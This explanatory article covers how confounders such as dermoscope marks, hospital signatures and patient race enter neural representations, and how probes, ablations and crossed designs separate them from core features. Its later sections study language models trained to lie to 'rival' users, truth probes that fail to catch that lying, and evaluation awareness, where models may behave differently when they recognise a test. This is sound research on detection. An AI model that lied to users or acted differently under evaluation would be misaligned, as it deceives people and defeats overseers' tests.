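# Confounders in Learned Representations: How They Mislead Interpretation and How to Separate Them from Causal Features

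## What a confounder is and what it means for a model to encode or use one

A confounder is a factor that influences two variables and so makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. For example, hot weather raises both ice-cream sales and burglaries, which makes them rise and fall together. Neural networks learn from correlations, so when a confounder affects the training data, a network tends to learn the resulting correlations alongside the relation its developers intended, or instead of it. The numbers that the network computes internally then reflect these correlations, and people who study those numbers to find out how the model works can misread them.

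Photographs used to train skin-cancer classifiers can contain marks left by the dermoscope, the magnifying instrument through which dermatologists photograph moles. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) investigated one such mark, dark corners. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) took 24,536 photographs from ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin images, after excluding every picture that already showed a microscope lens. They then deliberately inserted an artificial lens into some of the images of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They varied the share of melanoma images with the lens from 10% to 90%, training a separate classifier for each share and one more on clean images.

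A direction that separates the activations for melanoma and benign images may mostly encode the lens, so someone who receives one of these classifiers without its history could mistake that direction for the model's representation of melanoma. Finding the lens in the activations doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it. The early layers of the clean model also encoded the lens, because it was in the test pictures, but only the affected model carried that information through to the output. Getting the same diagnosis after erasing the lens from a photograph also doesn't show that the model lacks a lens feature.

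### Confounding in a graph with three nodes

In that experiment the label itself decided which pictures got a lens. In a hospital a third variable would more likely make the link. Say a specialist clinic sees many melanomas and usually photographs through an attachment that leaves a lens mark, while a general practice sees few melanomas and rarely uses the attachment. A causal graph, in which arrows run from cause to effect, then looks like this:

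lens mark ← clinic → melanoma

Give each place 1,000 photographs, with invented numbers:

| Place | Lens mark | Photographs | Melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic | yes | 800 | 320 (40%) |
| Specialist clinic | no | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| General practice | yes | 100 | 5 (5%) |
| General practice | no | 900 | 45 (5%) |

Across the two places combined, the mark looks informative, because 325 of the 900 marked photographs show melanoma (36%), compared with 125 of the 1,100 unmarked ones (11%). Conditioning on a variable means looking only at the cases where it has a given value. Conditioning on the clinic removes the difference, because the melanoma rate is 40% in one place and 5% in the other, whether or not the photograph is marked. Statisticians say that the mark and melanoma are conditionally independent given the clinic, and write it as p(melanoma | mark, clinic) = p(melanoma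 | clinic).

An intervention sets a variable's value directly, overriding whatever would normally determine it. It is written do(x), and in the causal graph it deletes every arrow that points into x. If we stamped the lens mark on all 2,000 photographs, 450 of the patients would still have melanoma, so p(melanoma | do(mark)) is 22.5%, the base rate, while p(melanoma | mark) was 36%. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives an everyday example. The barometer on an espresso machine predicts the pressure in the boiler, but breaking it and forcing the reading to zero doesn't change the pressure.

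Conditioning on the clinic only works if someone recorded the clinic. Without that record, a million more photographs would make the 36% estimate more precise but wouldn't clarify what it means. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) illustrates the general point with students. Those who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but more records of the same kind can't show whether working less would help. Answering that requires outside knowledge, in this case about aptitude, or data from interventions.

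Statisticians call any non-causal correlation spurious, whether it comes from chance or a third variable. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start from the same definition in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, but machine-learning researchers mostly use the word more loosely. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found very few formal causal definitions in a first round of 65 papers. They group the usual objections to these correlations into four: the correlation is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, isn't one a person would use, or does social harm. For someone auditing a model, a workable definition of a spurious correlation is one that does not come from the relation the model is meant to learn and that can disappear when conditions change.

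A core feature is a property of the input that predicts the target through the relation we want the model to learn, such as the pattern of pigment in a mole. A confounded feature predicts the target only because a confounder links them, such as the lens mark in the clinic example. Bell and Wang discuss a real case in which a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different spots, so its position indicates the hospital, and pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than at others.

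Ordinary training does not discourage this, because it minimises the average error over the training examples. Ye and colleagues point out that the model will favour the spurious attribute when it is the easier one to learn.

### Representations and the tools for reading them

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called activations, and the full list, or vector, of activations at a given layer for a given input is the representation at that layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, each token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image) has its own vector at each layer.

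A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where h is the representation and w and b are learned parameters. If the probe predicts well on held-out examples, the representation contains enough information to recover the property. The labelled examples used to train and test the probe are the audit data. They are separate from the model's training data and have their own correlations.

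A concept vector is a direction in activation space used to represent a concept. It can be the weights w of a linear probe, or the average activation over examples with the concept minus the average over examples without it. A common follow-up, testing with concept activation vectors, measures how sensitive the model's prediction is to a small step along that direction. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* that this method measures only association, so when two concepts tend to occur together, an apparent link between the prediction and one concept may reflect a link with the other.

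A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with most of the coefficients at zero. The directions are called features, and a person names each one afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the decomposition is not unique. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that a feature can be easy to interpret without mattering for what the model does.

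Ablation removes part of a model's activations and runs the rest of the computation without it. Researchers may set a component to zero, or remove the direction of a unit vector v by replacing the activation vector h with h − (h·v)v. Activation patching swaps in activations recorded on a different input. Both are interventions in the sense of the do-operator, applied to the model instead of the world. Their effects need careful interpretation because later parts of a network can partly compensate for what an ablation removed, as Hu and colleagues note.

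### Tied to the target, encoded, used

People often confuse three questions. The first is whether the feature has a real relation to the target in the world. The second is whether the model encodes the feature, meaning that some decoder can recover it from the representation. The third is whether the model uses the feature, meaning that the feature's representation causally affects the model's output. Measurements on the model alone cannot answer the first question.

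Su and Zhang (2026) formalize the two questions about the model in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, and also distinguish between kinds of encoding. Let M be the property, φ the representation and f the classifier.

- The representation encodes M if the mutual information between φ and M (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) exceeds some threshold above zero.
- A family of readouts, for instance all linear probes, decodes M if one of its members predicts M from φ with an expected error below a chosen tolerance.
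- The classifier uses M if its outputs under do(M = m₁) are distributed differently from its outputs under do(M = m₂), for some pair of values.

They then use toy examples to show that a representation can contain information about M without letting a readout predict M better than a constant guess, and that a classifier can ignore M even when a probe can decode it. In the first example, M follows a standard normal distribution and the representation stores only M², which gives the size of M but not its sign. Every readout must give the same answer for M and −M, so the guess that minimizes mean squared error is always zero, and the error never drops below 1, the variance of M. In the second example, the representation stores M and an unrelated variable Z separately, and the classifier outputs the sign of Z. A probe can read M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output.

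The definition of use involves changing the property M itself, not the model's activations. If changing M also changes other things in the picture, those changes may affect the output, which is one reason to edit activations as well.

Trained models show the same gaps. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma classifier, approved in Europe as a medical device, on photographs of the same lesions with and without violet surgical ink. The classifier correctly classified 84.1% of the 107 benign moles as benign without ink and 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. Ink does not make a mole malignant, but it caused the classifier to call moles malignant, probably because many of the melanomas in its training images were marked. A feature can therefore be causal inside the model but not in the patient,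 and a successful intervention on the model does not make a confounded feature a core one.

A model can also encode part of a task's structure yet seem not to need the directions that carry it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied tiny transformers, with two layers and one attention head, on sequences of nested brackets. Probes could read depth and distance in the nesting, but ablating the directions they found had almost no effect. The model depended on the identity of the most recently opened bracket, and masking the one attention link that fetched it made performance collapse. The experiment doesn't show whether large models behave this way.

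Whether a model encodes or uses a variable can also differ from layer to layer. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a language model that inferred how expert its conversation partner was. Probes read this best at layer 8, where changing it had no effect, while the same change had most of its effect when injected past the midpoint of the network. The study covered only one model and 28 base conversations. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in an image model that counts shapes. In the final layers, probes on the image patches containing a shape recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but patching one shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image could change the answer from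 1 to 2.

A model can't use information that is nowhere in its computation, so the middle-layer patches evidently held something about the count, even though the probe recovered it badly. A low probe score can reflect the choice of probe, layer and sample as well as the model itself.

### A pair of features to calculate with

A small numerical example lets us calculate the results that the various methods would give. It has a core feature a and a confounded feature c. Each equals +1 or −1, equally often, and the two agree in 90% of the training cases. In the skin example, a might represent whether the pigment pattern is suspicious and c whether the lens mark is present. Out of 1,000 training photographs, 450 have both at +1, 450 have both at −1, 50 have a at +1 and c at −1, and 50 have a at −1 and c at +1.

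Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is the average of the product ac. That product is +1 in 90% of cases and −1 in 10%, so the correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Only the 100 photographs where a and c disagree can show which of the two a model or probe relies on.

### When a confounded feature is a fair predictor

A model that relies on c is not necessarily broken. For example, the phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so brightness predicts tidal range although neither affects the other. Bell and Wang use this example to show that a technically spurious correlation can be stable and useful. Kaddour and colleagues call a model's reliance on spurious associations "a feature, not a bug", because a model that ignored them without being told to would waste information. People also rely on context. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark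 for image classifiers, describes this reliance as harmful when the context alone is enough to trigger a prediction, even with the object missing from the picture.

In the invented clinics, a receptionist who knew only which photographs had the lens mark would do well to call the marked patients first, as long as both clinics kept using the attachment as they do now. If the general practice bought the attachment and used it on 80% of its patients, as the specialists do, the melanoma rate among marked photographs would fall from 36% to 22.5%, and the mark would no longer help predict melanoma.

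Naming a model's feature after the wrong concept does harm even while the confounding correlation holds. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blue-whitish veil, a sign on a melanoma checklist, using images that an automatic labeller had scored high or low for it. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. Testing with concept vectors still identified veil as the classifier's concept, because the examples of veil came from the same labels as the training groups. When the researchers generated images and increased one concept setting at a time, the vascular setting changed the classifier's output about four times as much as the veil setting did. The settings were imprecise, especially the one for veil, but a doctor who trusted the name "veil" would probably have checked the wrong part of the lesion.

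## Listing the candidate confounders and tracing how they reach the activations

Rahman and colleagues could show that the veil classifier responded mostly to vascular structures because these were among the concepts they varied. An audit rarely finds a confounder that nobody thought of, so the first step is to list the candidates.

A good way to list candidate confounders is to draw the causal graph of how the data came about, starting with the input and the target. The next step is to follow a typical example through its history and ask who or what got into the dataset, where and with what equipment someone recorded it, what software processed it, and who assigned the label. Anything that could affect both the input and the target goes on the list, even if nobody recorded it.

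Brain-imaging researchers usually control for two to five variables, such as age, sex and brain volume. *DeepRepViz*, by Rane, Kim and colleagues, recommends checking every variable available in the study, because the research question, the sampling and the scanning can each add confounders outside that usual set. Following earlier work, it suggests running the same modelling pipeline once per variable, with that variable as the target. If the pipeline can predict scanner type from the images, and scanner type also differs between patients and controls, then scanner type belongs on the list of candidate confounders.

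A variable can also be a mediator, meaning it lies on the causal path between the two things being studied. Rane, Kim and colleagues found that a network trained to classify brains by sex had encoded total brain volume. Whether brain volume is a confounder or part of the answer depends on what the researcher wanted to know, and researchers can't determine this by measuring the network. Controlling for the wrong variable can introduce a new bias.

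### Five routes into the data

**A common cause.** Sex affects brain anatomy and, on average, how much people drink. Rane, Kim and colleagues used brain scans from 12,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, to train networks on tasks that included identifying chronic drinkers. They scored eight recorded variables from 0 to 1, multiplying how well a linear model predicts the variable from the network's last hidden layer (R²) by how closely that model's weights align with the network's output weights (absolute cosine). Sex scored highest, at 0.35, and most of the people the network labelled as heavy drinkers were men. The network performed poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 2.6%.

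**Selection of the sample.** Selection can create a correlation without any common cause. Suppose there are photographs of 1,000 skin lesions, 10% of which are malignant, and 20% of the photographs include a ruler, regardless of the diagnosis. A teaching archive keeps a photograph if the lesion is malignant or if there is a ruler to show its size. The archive then has 200 photographs with a ruler, 20 of which show malignant lesions, and 80 without a ruler, all of which show malignant lesions. A classifier trained on the archive would learn to predict cancer when the ruler is missing.

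Real samples are usually skewed in less obvious ways. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2023) cites collections of coronavirus genomes dominated by samples from the United States and Britain. Rich countries also tend to have more air connections, which help a virus spread, so these countries could introduce both sampling bias and additional confounders.

**Artefacts of collection.** In an Alzheimer's study that Rane, Kim and colleagues describe, most patients were scanned at 3 tesla and most controls at 1.5 tesla. The network put everyone scanned at 3 tesla in the high-risk group. A network can also classify images by a hospital's staining chemicals, or by a photographer's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class.

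**Wording and format in text.** If someone training a classifier to detect a language model's dishonest answers has to generate the dishonest examples with a special prompt, the classifier may learn to recognise the prompt's style. The layout of a benchmark's questions can be a confounder in the same way.

Some of these links are hard to guess, so a method that proposes candidates is useful. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) train a linear classifier on embeddings from a model that represents words and inputs in the same space. They initialise the weights for each class with the embedding of the class name. After training, they look for concepts that are close to the learned weights but unrelated to any class. For the ImageNet class "fire truck", one such concept was firemen. An image model fine-tuned on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in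 all 1,000 generated pictures of one. When the pictures also contained firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks.

Păduraru and colleagues also applied the method to online comments and notes from chest examinations. It doesn't need a validation set that happens to contain a fireman with a bird, but it takes its candidate concepts from captions and keywords, so it would probably miss a slight difference in staining that no caption mentions.

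**An agent's own behaviour.** In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that learns by acting and receiving rewards, and its actions determine which data it sees. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, compare this to living near a rooster. The crowing predicts the sunrise, and you find out that the sun doesn't depend on the crowing only if you move out of earshot.

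One of their toy environments shows when this happens. Two states lead to a reward. The easy one takes a single action to reach, and the remote one takes about n correct actions in a row. Feature f₁ signals the reward in both states but fails with probability p. Feature f₂ always signals it in the easy state and never in the remote one. If the agent ends up in the remote state a fraction q of the time, relying on f₁ gives an error rate of p and relying on f₂ gives q, so a learner does better with f₂ whenever q < p. For an agent that acts at random, q is roughly 1/2ⁿ. With n = 10 and p = 1%, f₂ gives about a tenth as many errors as f₁.

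Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, use the term causal confusion for an agent's reliance on correlations that may not hold in every situation. Researchers first noticed it in imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert. In Gajcin and Dusparic's example, a triage system learns that arm pain goes with heart attacks and sends someone with a minor arm injury to emergency care. Arm pain is still a good reason to treat an arm, so the same feature can be a core feature in one situation and a confounded one in another. The list of candidate confounders should therefore include the situations in which each one is a problem.

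A hidden factor can also drive both the agent's actions and something irrelevant that it observes. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, give a small model of this, with a hidden cause C and independent noise terms ξ, ε and η:

- action: a = C + ξ
- distractor: d = C + ε
- next state: s = βa + η

Suppose C has variance 1, β = 1, and the noise terms have standard deviations of 0.5 for ξ and ε and 2 for η. The action then has a correlation of 0.8 with the distractor, which it doesn't affect, and only 0.49 with the state, which it does affect. Choosing actions at random makes a independent of C, which removes the action's correlation with the distractor but not with the state.

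Liu and colleagues used this to filter an agent's observations, keeping only those whose behaviour changed when they randomised the agent's actions. In the hardest version of a simulated reaching task, the filtered agent averaged a return of 907, compared with 8 for an agent that saw everything and 13 for one that kept the observations with the highest mutual information with its actions. Distractors did less damage on a walking task with a medium level of them, where the unfiltered agent did slightly better than the filtered one (902 against 792).

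### Why training leaves a trace

Since ordinary training only minimises prediction error, a network will learn confounded features along with the rest. Self-supervised training has a similar effect because it rewards the network for capturing whatever recurs in the images, without using labels. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives this as the reason such models encode technical artefacts alongside biology.

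A network may rely on the confounded feature because it is simpler than the core feature, because the examples where it works vastly outnumber those where it fails, or because the core feature is too noisy to predict the target fully. Sreekumar and Boddeti tested these three explanations on artificial data with two related labels, mixing ordinary examples with some in which an intervention had broken the relation. When the core feature was easy to learn, networks given standard training relied on it until about 99% of the examples were ordinary. When it was complicated, networks relied on the confounded feature more often, and small networks did so more than large ones. When it was too noisy to allow a perfect score, large networks were instead more vulnerable, especially with few intervention examples.

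Language models also rely much more readily on some features of text than on others. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language. They repeated this with 37 features in 1,326 pairings and used the results to give each feature a strength, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicted which feature a fine-tuned classifier would follow in 92.4% of the pairs left out of the fit. Language was among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, so a detector trained to find them from imperfect data may learn a confounder instead.

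The features ranked differently for linear probes than for fine-tuned models. A feature's strength for a probe depended mostly on how far the feature moved the average activations. Describing the intended feature in the prompt steered most of the fine-tuned classifiers towards it, but barely changed the probes. Another language model wrote most of the passages, so some of the ranking may reflect how heavily that model expressed each feature.

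### How much of the representation a feature takes up

A feature that explains more of the variance in a model's activations isn't necessarily more important to the model. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a 32-bit string. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. The researchers then fitted a linear regression from each feature's value to the activations of the last hidden layer, to measure how much of the variance the feature explained. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report that the easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%.

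Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since training the hard feature first narrowed it. The rest seems to arise because there are several ways to compute a complicated feature, which spread its variance over different patterns. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four input bits, the gap disappeared. Features present in only 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

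The bias sometimes favours the more complex feature. In plain convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, an object's colour explained more of the variance in the activations than its shape did, as expected for the simpler feature. In ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, shape explained more when each image showed a single object, even though the networks learned colour first.

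Many interpretation methods pick out high-variance directions, so they can miss other features that a network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, a network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. They warn that sparse autoencoders may have the same problem, because their training objective favours features with high variance. Yet the networks did use the hard feature, and a smaller push was enough to flip the answer along its direction than along the easy feature's. A simple confounded feature such as a colour patch could therefore dominate a plot of the activations even if a more complicated core feature affected the output just as much.

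The bias carries over to models built on the representation. The researchers trained new classifiers on these activations, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

### Which neurons carry the confounded feature

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) looked for the neurons behind a known shortcut in skin photographs from ISIC, where coloured patches appear beside many benign lesions and no malignant ones. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, they made a heat map of the image regions that influenced it and calculated the share of the highlighted area that fell on the patch.

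In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded almost only to the patch, some almost only to the lesion, and many to both. Disconnecting the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a pasted-in patch only from 37% to 40%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised it to 71%, but the neurons that layer still used had almost the same average score as before (0.39 compared with 0.40). The patch remained in the representation, and the new layer only combined the neurons differently.

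They also searched the whole network for connections that carried information about the patch. Removing these connections nearly eliminated the patch's effect on the output, but it also lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to 49%, so the connections evidently carried some information about the disease too.

Vision transformers mixed the two even more. Le and colleagues found no clear group of patch neurons in one, and the average score was only 0.23. Some of its attention heads, which pass information between regions of the image, linked the lesion to the coloured patch. These scores depend on heat maps, which may not show everything a neuron responds to.

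*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with a different way of scoring neurons. It used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds that match the type of bird in 95% of the training images. In ResNet-50, keeping only the 100 neurons that depended most on the bird raised accuracy in the worst group from 60.2% to 67.7%. This didn't work in DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer, probably because each of its neurons mixes bird and background. Finding no "background neuron" in such a model therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the background.

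### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on huge numbers of microscope images of tissue and then reused for many diagnostic tasks. Hospitals cut, stain and scan tissue differently and see different patients, so the hospital can easily become a confounder.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier on the activations of one model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. The researchers also looked at the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2.

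The errors were also related to the centres. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and, when the answer was wrong, checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. In Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

A larger study from 2026 found the same problem in all 20 models it tested. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, the hospital could be predicted from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labeled a clearly malignant patch normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69 according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), but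 none was fully robust.

How much harm this does depends on the data for the final task. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, trained tumour classifiers on top of six foundation models and varied the correlation between hospital and diagnosis from none to perfect, while keeping it at zero in the test data. Accuracy fell as the correlation rose, but the size of the drop varied widely between foundation models. Averaged over the whole range, balanced accuracy on a breast cancer task was 89% with the CONCH model and 62% with KAIKO, using the same kind of classifier. When the correlation is perfect, a classifier can't use the training labels to separate hospital from disease, so whatever it gets right must come from the way the foundation model arranges its features.

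*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. A model can encode which hospital a slide came from and still make good diagnoses if its final classifier was trained on enough variety to ignore this information.

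### Patient race in chest X-ray models

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks reached an area under the curve of 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Body-mass index, one possible explanation, predicted race barely better than chance. Many people worried that a network that detects disease could pick up the same information and treat groups of patients differently.

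*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker et al., 2023) argues that decoding race from a disease detector's activations is not enough to show that the detector uses it. Disease detectors made different kinds of errors for different racial groups, but part of the difference disappeared when the researchers resampled the test data to correct for differences in the groups' make-up and disease rates.

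By contrast, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) concludes that disease classifiers do use demographic shortcuts, because models that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. This is better evidence of use than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation across models, and something else about the models could cause both the stronger encoding and the larger gaps.

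### A worked list for skin photographs

The ISIC photographs that Le and colleagues used for training are a good example because some of the confounders are already known. The set contains 11,840 benign images and 1,571 malignant ones. Le and colleagues suspect patches, rulers, surgical marks and black borders, and the other rows come from considering how such a collection is assembled. Except for the patch counts, the links to the diagnosis are guesses that need to be checked.

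| Candidate | Route | Possible link to the diagnosis | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patch | Artefact | In 5,526 benign images (47%) and no malignant ones | Treat as a confounder from the start |
| Ruler | Artefact | Doctors may measure the lesions that worry them | Count by diagnosis |
| Surgical ink | Artefact | Doctors mark lesions they plan to remove | Count by diagnosis; ink already misled a commercial classifier |
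| Black border or dark corners | Artefact | Instruments differ between clinics, and so do melanoma rates | Count by diagnosis and by clinic |
| Clinic or source collection | Common cause | Determines the equipment and the mix of patients | Look for it in the image records |
| Age | Common cause | Changes the skin and raises the risk of melanoma | Decide whether the model may use it |
| Body site | Common cause | Affects hair, skin texture and exposure to the sun | Compare sites across diagnoses |
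| Reason for inclusion | Selection | Benign lesions may be there only because they looked suspicious | Ask the curators how they chose images |

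## Building test data in which the concept and the confounder come apart

An auditor who has listed the candidate confounders needs examples in which the concept and each candidate disagree. In the invented example from earlier, the suspicious pigment a and the lens mark c agree in 900 of 1,000 photographs. If someone fits a probe on only those 900, the labels for a and c are identical, or aliased, and the data can't show whether the probe detects the pigment or the lens mark.

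### Why no analysis can separate labels that always agree

The argument takes four steps:

1. A fitting procedure receives activations and a list of labels. The name that the researcher gives the list is not part of the input.
2. If the lists for two properties are identical, the procedure receives the same input for both and returns the same probe.
3. Any score calculated on examples of this kind, including accuracy on held-out ones, is therefore the same under either name.
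4. Only examples on which the labels differ can favour one name over the other.

Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't help, and neither does a more powerful probe.

When the concept and confounder labels agree on a share p of the examples, only the remaining share, 1 − p, provides evidence for separating the two. An auditor who wants about m disagreements therefore needs about m/(1 − p) examples. Getting 25 disagreements takes about 250 photographs at 90% agreement, as with the pigment and the lens, and about 2,500 at 99%. At 100%, no sample is large enough because it contains no disagreements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives this rule as a minimum, because the number of disagreements in a sample varies by chance and 25 may be too few for a precise score.

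### A game with an ally and a rival

Some researchers hope to catch language models lying by using probes to read the truth from their activations. Jayabahu built a game to test how aliasing affects such probes. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the other one.

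| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so a probe fitted to those trials could equally well be called a truth probe or a prescribed-answer probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe would give opposite outputs.

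Jayabahu scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example labelled 1 than to a randomly chosen example labelled 0, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0.

Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two where the bit is 0. That makes four pairs, and the trial with bit 1 has the higher score in only one of them (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. The prescribed answer swaps the labels, so every wrongly ranked pair becomes a correctly ranked one and the AUROC is 0.75. On rival trials, the two values always sum to one:

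AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the activations still encoded the secret bit. Someone who trusted the name "truth probe" might misread the 0.006 as evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

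The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The mixed probe had about 700 training examples and the ally probe about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers. The mixed probe also needs labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that hasn't yet been caught deceiving.

The prompt stated the bit, so the probe may also have detected a copy of it carried over from the prompt. In another version of the game, the model had to compute the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The mixed probe could decode a stated bit by layer 4, but on the queue version it stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. This suggests that the probe detected something the model had computed, although no model deceived reliably in the queue version.

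A probe fitted on aliased labels can still track the right one. Two other models in the game ended up giving every rival the same answer, and probes fitted on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) had already noticed that such probes could track either the truth or the model's output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. The correct answer and the model's output matched on Alice's prompts, so only Bob's prompts could show which one a probe tracked. Probes fitted on Alice's prompts usually still predicted the correct answer on Bob's, especially in the middle layers.

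### Refitting the probe for each condition

Researchers often compare prompts, models or stages of training by fitting a new probe for each. A difference in the probes' scores can then come from the representations or from the probes themselves.

Jayabahu tested this with 15 wordings of the instruction about rivals, given to Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. Probes fitted separately on each wording's ally trials had AUROCs for truth ranging from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one reference wording and frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both classified the held-out ally trials perfectly, so testing on ally trials alone would not have revealed the refitted probe's failure.

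Refitting a probe is sometimes better than freezing it. A frozen probe tests whether one direction carries over to a new condition, so it can fail even when a refitted probe would show that the information is still recoverable there. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on the game with a stated bit to the queue version, the score fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while probes refitted on the queue version reached 1.000.

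### A crossed design, step by step

A crossed design contains every combination of concept and confounder values. If each combination has the same number of examples, knowing the confounder doesn't help predict the concept.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used one to study evaluation awareness, a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety tests will be misleading. Earlier studies had looked for this ability by fitting probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. But benchmark questions also follow rigid templates, such as four options marked A to D, so context and format were aliased. Devbunova's procedure separates them:

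1. Choose the two properties to cross. Here they were context (a test or ordinary use) and format (a benchmark template or free text).
2. Fill the cells that occur naturally. Three benchmarks of school and university questions, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, supplied the tests in benchmark format. Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, supplied the ordinary use in free text.
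3. Construct the missing cells. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote the chat messages as benchmark questions, apart from those that wouldn't fit a template. For tests in free text, Devbunova took opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogues.
4. Match other properties that could give the answer away. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin, which gave 1,076 of each.
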